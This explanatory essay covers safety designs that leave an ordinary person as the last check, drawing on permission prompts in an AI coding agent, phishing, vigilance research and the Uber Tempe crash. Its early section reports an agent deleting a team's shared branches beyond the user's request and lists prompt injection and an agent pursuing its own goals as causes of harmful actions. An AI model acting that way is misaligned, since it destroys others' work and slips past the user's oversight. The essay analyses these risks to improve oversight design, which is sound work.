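# Safety designs that make an ordinary human the last line of defence

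## What it means to make an ordinary person the last check

Systems that handle dangerous events usually have several defences in a row, and the final one is often a person. A *last human check* is the point where a system relies on a person, not a technical barrier, to stop a harmful event that earlier defences let through. Pilots and reactor operators train for this role, but it also falls to people who didn't choose it, such as an office worker reading email, a programmer using an AI tool, a reader looking at a labelled post, or a clerk who signs off what a computer recommends.

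### Four versions of the same design

One example of this design is Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. It is an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. The user then sees a *permission prompt*, a request to approve one proposed action before it runs. The user can approve the action once or allow it from then on.

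Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project, and branches can exist both on the user's own machine and on a server that a whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked some out by pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In Manual mode, the user sees a command like that as a line of text with a choice beneath it, and has to notice that a routine cleanup has become an irreversible deletion.

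Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might propose something harmful. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may misjudge how far the effects reach, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent read (prompt injection). Or the agent may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it published the list. The user gets much the same approval prompt in every case.

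Most Claude Code users no longer start in manual mode. In August 2026, Anthropic began moving new sessions to a mode in which a *classifier*, an automated check that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked, reviews actions in the user's place (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Claude Code still falls back to manual approval by the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

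A company's email filter removes the malicious messages it recognises, but an employee has opened one it missed. The message looks like a supplier's invoice and links to a fake login page. No alarm goes off, so the employee has only the message itself and whatever they remember from a training course to go on.

A content warning puts the reader in a milder version of the same position. The platform leaves the material up with a notice above it, and the reader decides whether to continue and how much to believe. A chatbot's notice that it can make mistakes likewise leaves users to check its answers.

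The clerk's case differs in who gets hurt. A program in a benefits office marks a claim as probable fraud and recommends stopping the payment, and the clerk confirms or overrides it. The danger is that the program is wrong, which would harm a claimant who isn't in the room.

All four follow the same sequence. A danger passes the earlier layers, and some signal of it reaches a person, such as a prompt, an odd sender address, a label, or a recommendation that doesn't fit the file. The person has to notice the signal, understand it, judge whether this case is dangerous, and act. If they fail at any point, nothing else stops the harm, though it may be repaired later if a colleague restores the branches from a backup or the claimant wins an appeal.

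Stopping a real danger is a *hit*, and letting one pass is a *miss*. Stopping something harmless is a *false alarm*. Engineers who build classifiers usually call a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. The person feels the effects of a false alarm straight away, because the work stops or the supplier doesn't get paid. The harm from a miss may come weeks later and may fall on someone else.

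The wider term, *human in the loop*, covers any arrangement in which a person must approve, correct or be able to stop an automated decision, whether or not there are other safeguards after that person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to several sources, including aviation, where the person prevents accidental harm, and autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave acts. Users of AI agents now have both duties.

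The phrase also appears in technical standards. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting AI models to databases and other outside software, advises that there should "always be a human in the loop" who can refuse an action. It uses "MUST" for a server's duties, such as validating inputs and limiting how often a model can call a tool, but only "SHOULD" for the confirmation prompt, so the prompt is recommended but not required.

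### Where the person can fail

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) gives designers a checklist for finding these failures before an attacker does. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, adapted it from research on how people process warnings. The table paraphrases its main steps and applies them to the branch deletion.

| Step | What the designer should ask | How the user could fail |
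|---|---|---|
| Notice | Does the person see the signal, and attend to it for long enough? | Presses "approve" while reading something else |
| Understand | Does the person know what it means and what to do about it? | Doesn't realise that the command acts on the shared server |
| Remember and apply | Does the person recall earlier training and see that it fits this case? | Knows that deletions are risky but doesn't recognise this as one |
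| Intend | Does the person believe the signal and care enough to respond? | Wants the job finished and assumes the agent is right |
| Be capable | Does the person have the knowledge, skill and tools to respond? | Can't find out which branches colleagues still need |
| Act | Does the person carry out the response correctly? | Means to refuse and hits the wrong key |

Cranor did not intend the steps as a strict sequence, since people skip some and repeat others. Still, a long list should worry a designer, because small failure rates compound. If a user clears each of the six steps nine times in ten, given success at the steps before it, the chance of clearing all six is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. That user would miss nearly half the dangers.

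The weak points differ between designs. Cranor places security messages on a scale from passive to active. A permission prompt is at the active end because work cannot continue until the user responds, so the user is unlikely to miss it completely. Problems arise instead when the user has to understand the prompt and form an intention to act on it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also affects these stages. A small label beside an article is passive, and a reader can miss it altogether.

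The phishing email differs from the other cases because it may carry no warning. The employee has to remember a training course, perhaps from months ago, and recognise that it applies to an email unlike the course's examples. A warning that appears at the moment of danger removes most of that work.

People can also complete every step and still miss the threat. Cranor gives the example of someone who opens attachments only from people they know. The rule is easy to follow, but it fails when a friend's infected computer mails a worm to everyone in its address book. Attackers can also hide or imitate the signal. The Model Context Protocol requires applications to distrust a tool's notes about its own behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, because an attacker may have written the notes that an approver relies on.

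### Why engineers put warnings third

Safety engineers dealt with this problem in physical products long before permission prompts existed, and they rank their options. Laughery and Wogalter (2010) summarize the ranking in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*: design the hazard out, failing that guard against it, and only then warn. A hair-spray maker who replaces a flammable propellant with a nonflammable one has designed the hazard out. Two-handed controls on a punch press are a guard, because they keep the operator's fingers out from under the piston when it comes down. Warnings come third because they depend on a person, who may not see them, may not understand them, or may understand them and carry on anyway.

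The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) has a longer list for military equipment, in order of decreasing effectiveness. Engineers should first eliminate the hazard, then change the design to make an accident rarer or milder, then add devices that interrupt the accident, then add warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective gear come last. Engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone for the two most severe classes of hazard, which start at a permanent partial disability or a loss of $1 million. They may never record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings.

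In the branch example, the first option is an agent account that can't delete anything on the server. A guard might be a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the agent can act freely without touching the shared copy. The permission prompt is harder to classify, but for practical purposes it is a warning, because it protects nobody once the user stops thinking about it, whereas the press protects a daydreaming operator as well as an alert one. The prompt does resemble a guard in that the command can't run without approval, and Laughery and Wogalter count a doctor's prescription as a procedural guard on medicines.

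The Department of Defense makes a similar distinction for software. One of its categories covers programs whose commands another controller must complete, which is close to how a permission prompt works. The category also requires redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition, so a system whose only protection is a user with an approve button would not qualify.

### Layers, and the last layer

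In *Human error* (2000), written for doctors, the University of Manchester psychologist James Reason gave the best-known description of how such layers fail together. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or procedures. Reason compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm normally occurs only when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

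In the Swiss cheese model of safety, a hole in a middle slice does no damage as long as a later slice is solid at that spot. No slice comes after the last one, so every danger the person there misses causes an accident. The earlier layers have also removed the dangers they could recognise, so those that reach the person tend to look harmless.

Reason separates two sources of holes. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as the user's approval of the deletion. *Latent conditions* come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as giving the agent's account deletion rights it didn't need or leaving the server out of the prompt. The precise form of the next active failure is hard to predict, but latent conditions can be found and fixed beforehand. An inquiry that looks only at the user's click misses them.

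### What "ordinary" means

People can be very good at guarding against accidents. James Reason points to nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, which have had few serious accidents given the dangers involved. These organisations expect errors, train their staff to catch them, and rehearse both familiar failures and imagined ones. Reason thought it hard, even unnatural, for an individual to stay uneasy all the time, but the culture of these organisations provides reminders.

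An ordinary person here means someone who came to do something else and wants to finish it. They have little or no training in the danger they are supposed to catch. Unlike a control-room operator, who works a shift and is there to watch, they have no set time when their watch begins and no one assigned to relieve them.

"Ordinary" describes a person's position more than their level of skill. A senior engineer who approves an agent's commands between two meetings is ordinary, and Anthropic itself notes that with permission prompts, developers often have to make security decisions in the middle of their projects. Mitchell and colleagues describe this person as both user and overseer, someone who wants the agent to get on with the task but must also be ready to stop it. The clerk comes closest to the operator because checking is part of the clerk's paid work, but a clerk with a queue to clear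 has another task as well.

Experts can also fail as the last check. Cranor warns that they may second-guess a warning and wrongly decide that the risk is small. Reason gives the example of the operators at Chernobyl, who switched off one safety system after another.

### Why designers choose the person anyway

The most obvious reason to rely on a person is cost. Laughery and Wogalter discuss a turkey fryer that tips over easily and spills hot oil. Its manual tells owners to keep children and pets away. A fourth leg, shorter legs or a ring around the base would protect people better, probably for little money, but a sentence in the manual costs even less. In software, relying on the user can have a bigger advantage, because a fully automatic control may also be slow or block legitimate work.

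A better reason is that the person has information the system lacks. Only the user knows what they meant by "old branches", and the employee knows whether an invoice is due. This justifies asking users what they intended, but gives much less support to asking them whether a long shell command is safe, which many of them can't tell. The clerk may have no information about the claimant beyond what is on the screen.

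Designers also want to respect choice. When Cranor wrote, browser makers believed they had to let users continue to a suspected phishing site, although she thought blocking it outright was arguably better if the detector raised few enough false alarms. Car makers warn against reclining a seat in a moving car because the seat belt doesn't work properly in that position, yet they keep the feature because they believe buyers want it and because a tired driver can park and sleep. Laughery and Wogalter describe a guard that would keep most of that freedom by preventing the seat from reclining while the engine runs and the car from pulling away while the seat is down. Choice and protection conflict less often than one would think from the usual warning label. The argument for respecting choice is stronger for content warnings, since they should serve an adult's freedom to decide what to read.

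Making an ordinary person the last check also gives that person responsibility. In its security guidance, Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands". Mitchell and colleagues argue that users now bear almost all the burden of overseeing AI agents but get almost none of the tools they would need to do it. A quarter of a century earlier, Reason observed that separating a person's unsafe act from the institution around it suits managers and, at least in Britain, is legally convenient. A prompt that stops very little can therefore still be useful to its maker, because it shifts some of the blame to the user.

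Cranor's procedure has designers list every point where security depends on a person, automate what they can, identify how people will fail at the rest, and then try to prevent those failures. Early antivirus programs, for example, made users decide what to do about each virus, while later ones quarantined the file automatically. If people still fail too often, Cranor sends the designer back to the automation step, where a tool that first looked too unreliable may prove more reliable than the person. Comparing the two requires an estimate of how often the person misses a danger, measured under realistic conditions, with dangers as rare as in ordinary work.

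## Base rates and the detection of rare dangers

A miss rate alone is not enough to compare a person with an automatic check. An employee who lets three in ten phishing emails through may be unable to tell them from real invoices, or may tell them apart fairly well but hesitate to report them because a false alarm delays a supplier's payment. Training in spotting fakes might help in the first case but would do little in the second. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study the limits of the senses, provides separate measures of how well people distinguish threats from harmless cases and how readily they report them.

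### Two ways to miss a danger

Suppose we could score how suspicious each email seems to the employee. Harmless emails mostly get low scores and phishing emails mostly get high ones. On a graph, the two groups form bell curves that overlap, because a badly typed invoice from a real supplier can look worse than a careful fake. The employee sets a cut-off and treats every email above it as dangerous. Phishing emails above the cut-off are hits, those below it are misses, and harmless emails above it are false alarms.

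Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe performance with two quantities. *Sensitivity* (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so it measures how well the person tells dangerous cases from harmless ones. The *criterion* (c) is the position of the cut-off, or how much evidence the person demands before saying "danger". Nobody can observe either one directly, but both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

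d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A criterion of zero puts the cut-off midway between the two curves, and a positive criterion is stricter.

An employee who catches 84% of phishing emails and wrongly suspects 16% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a criterion of 0. There are two ways for this employee's misses to nearly double:

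| | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 16% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Worse sensitivity | 31% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Stricter criterion | 31% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |

If sensitivity has worsened, the employee finds it harder to tell the two kinds of email apart, perhaps because the fakes have improved. If the criterion has become stricter, the employee can tell them apart as well as before but wants more proof before acting. Misses are the same in both cases, so only the false alarms can be used to tell which change took place. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that this test fails if false alarms are already close to zero, because they have no room to fall. A company that records only successful attacks can't run the test.

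The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reports evidence for a related measure in which the curve for dangerous bags is about 1.7 times as wide as the curve for harmless ones. When the widths differ like this, a change in criterion alone can look like a change in d′.

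### How many warnings are true

Automatic filters also have hit rates and false-alarm rates. The chance that a filter's warning is correct depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are dangerous. Suppose a filter flags 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones, and one case in 1,000 is dangerous. The chance that a warning is correct is then about 2%, not 90%.

Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the filter flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless cases, which is 4,995. That makes 5,085 warnings, of which 90, or about 1.8%, are true. Someone who assumes that a warning is false will be right about 55 times out of 56.

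In general, if p is the base rate, h the filter's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of warnings that are true = hp ÷ [hp + f(1 − p)]

When p is small, nearly all cases are harmless, so the share of warnings that are true depends mostly on f. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% lifts that share only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Cutting false alarms raises it far more, but the method matters. Engineers can build a filter with better sensitivity, which raises fewer false alarms and still catches 90% of dangers. They can also make the old filter's criterion stricter, but it then misses more dangers. The figures for the old filter assume the same bell curves as before.

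| False-alarm rate | Better filter: warnings that are true | Old filter, stricter: warnings that are true | Old filter, stricter: dangers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 7% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 30% | 43% |

A vendor who advertises fewer false alarms may have done either. With the stricter setting in the bottom row, nearly a third of warnings are true, so users have much more reason to take them seriously. But the filter gives no warning of more than half the dangers.

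### People miss more of what is rare

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer face a base rate close to the one in this example. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, and notes that screening misses 20 to 30% of breast cancers. Laboratory experiments on visual search have usually put a target in at least half the pictures, which could make people look better at the task than they are.

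In 2005 Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard Medical School, published a study with Horowitz and Kenner on whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched pictures somewhat like the X-rays that airport screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. This rise in the miss rate is called the *prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found it with road hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

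In signal detection theory, most of the change is in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with rare targets, usually in 2 to 5% of pictures, to one with targets in about half. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, a sign of possible publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

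Impatience is one possible cause of missed rare targets, since people who keep answering "nothing there" answer faster and faster, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, the security writer Schneier (2010) reproduced the abstract of an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. The volunteers' criterion shifted toward answering "target" and their false alarms increased, but they gave this now routine answer no faster than before.

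A stricter criterion for rare dangers can be reasonable. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′, where p is the base rate, d′ is the person's sensitivity and ln is the natural logarithm. With a sensitivity of 2 and a base rate of one in 1,000, this criterion is about 3.5. The person then catches fewer than 1% of the dangers and almost never raises a false alarm. With a criterion of 0, they would catch 84% of the dangers but raise about 160 false alarms for every 1,000 cases.

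If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion falls to ln[(1 − p) ÷ (pk)] ÷ d′. In this example, it reaches zero when a miss is about 1,000 times as bad. People who serve as a last check therefore need to know and feel how much worse a miss is before their criterion will suit the job, but on an ordinary working day they learn mostly about the harm false alarms do.

Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts in experiments where people got feedback after every picture on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct. The same review describes experiments on face matching, blood cells and road hazards in which the prevalence effect appeared only when people got feedback. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate the problem for an office worker, who seldom learns whether a reported email was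 really an attack. A programmer approving an AI agent's commands probably works in conditions closer to the laboratory's, because each harmless command visibly works.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) offered a more hopeful account. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The other ten missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures had one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when one in 50 did. Those with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Nearly all the corrections turned misses into hits, so people had often noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong button.

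The experiment had only ten people in each group, too few to show that the effect disappears, and misses still rose from 4% to 10%. But the drop from 31% to 10% is large, and it suggests that an undo option is valuable wherever people make quick, repetitive decisions. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that it would help radiologists as much, because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while the volunteers took less than three seconds.

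Training doesn't seem to remove the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe compared results from volunteers and radiologists, and both groups missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, airport screeners searched simulated cabin baggage for an hour, and their criterion for reporting a target also shifted with the share of bags that contained one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists US airport screeners among those affected and calls the effect stubborn. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study of radiologists in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy.

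All of these people were searching pictures rather than handling emails. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, simulated clerical work in which participants handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. At 1%, each participant met only three attacks, so individual scores were coarse. The 1% rate is still ten times the rate in the filter example.

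### What a better filter leaves behind

The filter in the example flags 5,085 of the 100,000 cases and passes the other 94,915, including the ten dangers it missed. A person who reviews the flagged cases finds a danger in one out of 56. A person who receives the rest, like an employee behind an email filter, encounters a danger in about one of every 9,500 cases, compared with one in 1,000 without a filter. If engineers improve the filter to catch 99% of dangers, with the same false-alarm rate, the employee encounters one in about 95,000.

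As automation stops more attacks, the person becomes more likely to miss those that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". They also consider how an attacker might exploit this by making attacks rare enough to defeat the human operator instead of the software. Defenders can work against the effect by planting harmless test attacks, so that employees see suspicious emails more often.

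The remaining dangers are rarer and harder to detect. They tend to look harmless, which brings the employee's two bell curves closer together. Their rarity also makes the criterion stricter, so the employee has both problems in the first table at once.

Some kinds of danger are much rarer than danger in general. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players inspect luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had the least practice at recognising the rarest items, so the criterion may not explain the whole gap. An employee facing a new type of attack is in much the same position,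 because the attack is both rare and unfamiliar.

Filters can still be useful. Suppose that an employee working alone misses 30% of attacks. A filter that stops 90% of attacks lets only 10% through, so the company is better off even if the employee misses all of those. But it would be wrong to multiply the 10% by the 30% and promise that only 3% of attacks will succeed, because the employee's miss rate may be higher behind the filter. If it rises to 80%, then 8% of attacks will succeed. The calculation needs a miss rate measured behind the filter, on the cases it lets through.

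### When ignoring the advice is rational

The usual response to missed dangers is to tell people to be more careful. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research attacked that response on economic grounds. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice, because following it costs them more than the attacks do. Advice is worth following only if

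ΔCost < Δp × H

where ΔCost is the effort it takes, Δp is the reduction in the user's chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm to a victim.

For phishing, Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year and assumed that each victim lost ten hours. That is an average of about 2.2 minutes a year per user. Reading web addresses carefully for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Advice that removed the risk entirely would justify at most 0.36 seconds of effort a day. (Herley gives this figure for advice that halves the risk, but by the same reasoning that would justify only 0.18 seconds.) Valuing time at twice the US minimum wage, Herley put the cost of 180 million American adults spending a minute a day at $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the time that victims lost.

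Counting direct financial losses hardly changed the result. Herley put direct phishing losses in the US at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Banks refunded most of it. Herley argues that security experts err by describing the worst-case harm, while users respond to the average harm. When 0.37% of people become victims, the harm to each victim is 270 times the average across all users. Browser warnings about a website's security certificate were worse still, because as far as Herley could tell all of them were false alarms, and people learn to ignore such warnings.

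The argument is strong for the case Herley chose, a private user facing a small, refundable loss. But it takes the victim rate as given, and that rate might rise if the people who now check their links stopped. Herley also acknowledged that nobody knew the rate for most attacks.

The conclusion changes when a single miss is very costly. On Herley's figures, if a minute a day prevents every successful attack, the effort is worthwhile once a miss costs more than roughly $24,000, the value of about 1,640 hours of work. Few people would lose that much from a personal account after the bank's refund. An employee who can pay company invoices might lose it through one email, and an AI agent with access to a shared server might cause far greater losses.

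The base rate also affects whether a careful look is worth the time. Suppose that a careful look at one case takes 30 seconds and raises the chance of stopping a danger by 50 percentage points. With one danger in 1,000 cases, looking carefully is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as losing more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The threshold is only 56 minutes for cases the filter flagged, but about 158 hours, or nearly four working weeks, for those it passed. It can therefore make sense for the same person to study every flagged email and skim the rest, even though skimming lets the last few attacks through.

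Herley's rule also depends on whose harm is counted in H. Herley counted mainly users' losses, since the question was why users behave as they do. In an office, the employee does the checking but the company bears most of the loss, so following advice can be worthwhile for the company but not for the employee. A company can reduce this mismatch by giving employees time to check and by not punishing false alarms. The mismatch is greatest for the clerk who confirms a computer's fraud flags, because a wrongly stopped payment deprives the claimant of rent money without harming the clerk, while every minute spent reading the file makes the clerk's queue longer.

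## How attention falls during long monitoring

Rare dangers are easy to miss even for someone who has just started looking, and people detect fewer of them the longer they look. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Research on it began during the Second World War, when British aircrew searched radar screens for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that these observers missed more signals the longer they watched, despite extensive training and strong reasons to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

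### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display and published his results in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like a clock hand, taking one equal step per second. Now and then it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report it. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. At those rates, one step in every 100 to 150 was a signal.

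Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. Performance fell sharply after the first half hour and stayed low until the end of the watch, but people who took the break started their second session fully recovered.

Two more groups did the two-hour watch. One also had to listen for a telephone, which rang once, after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but it improved sharply when the phone rang. The other group also saw a second board, on which an aircraft appeared to enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

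Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, summarise Mackworth's work as showing that interruptions help and that urging people to be attentive does not. They add that he could also reduce or remove the decrement by giving people feedback on their performance. The phone call both interrupted people and urged them to be attentive, so it does not cleanly separate the two effects. The instruction given in advance failed more clearly, and most safety advice also reaches ordinary people in advance.

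The loss is often smaller than people think. The National Academies put it at about 10% after half an hour on Mackworth's clock, with a slower decline over the rest of the two-hour watch. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal stayed in one place, like a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, like a clock hand, produced a bigger loss, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. Teichner also complained that few experimenters had properly measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, so it was hard to say how much their detection had declined.

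### What declines

For 15 years, researchers mostly counted missed signals. In 1963 they began using signal detection theory to study which part of detection was failing, and they immediately disagreed about the answer.

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory tested people with sounds and lights and concluded that their criterion for reporting a signal became stricter over time while their sensitivity (d′) held steady. But the people in that experiment did not detect fewer signals as time passed, so there was no decrement to explain. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused, and found that sensitivity fell. It fell even in a forced-choice version, in which people must choose between alternatives and can't hold back from reporting a signal.

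The pace of the two tasks could explain some of the difference. Mackworth and Taylor's volunteers responded about every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less often. But when Broadbent and Gregory ran new experiments in 1965 with a flash every 3.5 seconds, they again found no fall in sensitivity.

Jerison and Pickett suggested another explanation in 1963, that people sometimes stop attending to the display. Someone who looks away or daydreams produces no hits or false alarms meanwhile, which can look like a change in both sensitivity and criterion in the data. Suppose an observer has the same rates as the employee in the earlier email example, with 84% hits and 16% false alarms (a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0). If this observer ignores the display half the time, the rates drop to 42% and 8%. The formulas then give a sensitivity of about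 1.2 and a criterion of about 0.8, even though the observer sees and decides as before when paying attention.

Some evidence suggests that people miss signals partly because they look away. People usually do better at listening tasks than at watching tasks, and the National Academies describe an experiment that closed the gap by keeping people so close to the display that they couldn't look away. But detections also decline during listening tasks, so looking away can't fully explain the decline.

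Later reviews disagreed about how often sensitivity falls. In the 1970s John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter and that sensitivity often didn't fall. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many such falls could be an illusion, because easy tasks produce too few false alarms for the test that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe. Thomson's group asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals and gave some of them other animals' names as decoys. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and decoys, the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not.

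Klein and Feltmate accept that rare false alarms and lapses of attention can each make sensitivity appear to decline when it hasn't. They still think it would be wrong to reject sensitivity loss in every kind of task, and they expect several causes to act together in different proportions. The evidence for a stricter criterion is the most consistent. Some newer experiments vary the strength of the signal, so that a miss on an obvious signal reveals a lapse. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the first of these experiments found a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, but later ones confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

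A designer can make the message on the screen clearer, which may help someone whose sensitivity has fallen but not someone who isn't looking at the screen.

### Exhausted attention or attention elsewhere

According to one group of theories, monitoring uses up a limited mental resource that only rest can restore. In favour of this view, harder tasks tend to produce steeper declines in attention, lack of sleep makes the declines worse, and people often report stress and fatigue after monitoring. According to a rival group, the resource stays constant, but people gradually shift it to something else. In the opportunity-cost version, people weigh a dull task against more rewarding uses of their attention, though not necessarily consciously. In favour of this view, people report more stray thoughts as a task goes on, and rewards for good performance can improve their vigilance.

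The remedy depends on which theory is right. An exhausted person needs a rest or a replacement, while a person whose attention has drifted may only need a reason to refocus. Mackworth's results with half-hour breaks fit either theory. His results with the phone call fit the drifting-attention theory better, because performance rose even though the call gave people hardly any rest.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the theories directly in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. In their first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each, about one per second. They had to press the space bar for a zero and do nothing for a D or a backward D. The nine-minute task had five blocks, each with 15 zeros among 90 characters. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each block, but only about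 half the students saw their accuracy score during it.

Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without feedback but by only 0.03 with it. If monitoring drained a resource, feedback might have made people try harder and score better throughout, but their performance should still have declined at the same rate, because they got no extra rest.

Part of this difference arose because the students with feedback improved between the first and second blocks. From the second block on, their sensitivity also fell, by roughly half as much as the other group's in standardised terms.

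The second experiment doubled the task to 18 minutes, with 99 new students. This time both groups declined clearly from the first block to the last, by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and 0.40 with it. Feedback no longer prevented the decline but still reduced it by more than half.

Robison and colleagues found no benefit from feedback in a third experiment, with 281 students at the University of Notre Dame. These students had scored higher on reasoning tests than those in the first experiment. When the researchers added the test scores to their analysis, they found that feedback had helped mainly the lower scorers. They had not planned this analysis, and the two groups of students may have differed in other ways.

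The first two experiments count against simple exhaustion, because an accuracy score doesn't give anyone a rest. They fit better with the idea that attention drifts and people can bring it back. Exhaustion could still explain the results if feedback makes people use more of a shrinking supply of attention, and the third experiment shows that feedback doesn't always help. It's also unclear why feedback works when it does. In the third experiment, students who got feedback reported no more motivation than those who didn't.

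An office that wanted to copy the method would need to know the right answers, but a company usually doesn't know which attacks its employees missed. The type of feedback may matter too. Robison's students got a summary every minute and a half, whereas in experiments on rare targets, feedback after every picture was associated with a larger shift towards answering "nothing there".

### The Uber crash in Tempe

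On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed, by steering, braking or pressing a button. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, so the operator was the last safeguard.

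The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). By the time the system recognised that a crash was imminent, the situation was beyond what it was designed to handle.

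Bus & Motorcoach News reported that video from inside the car showed the operator looking for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

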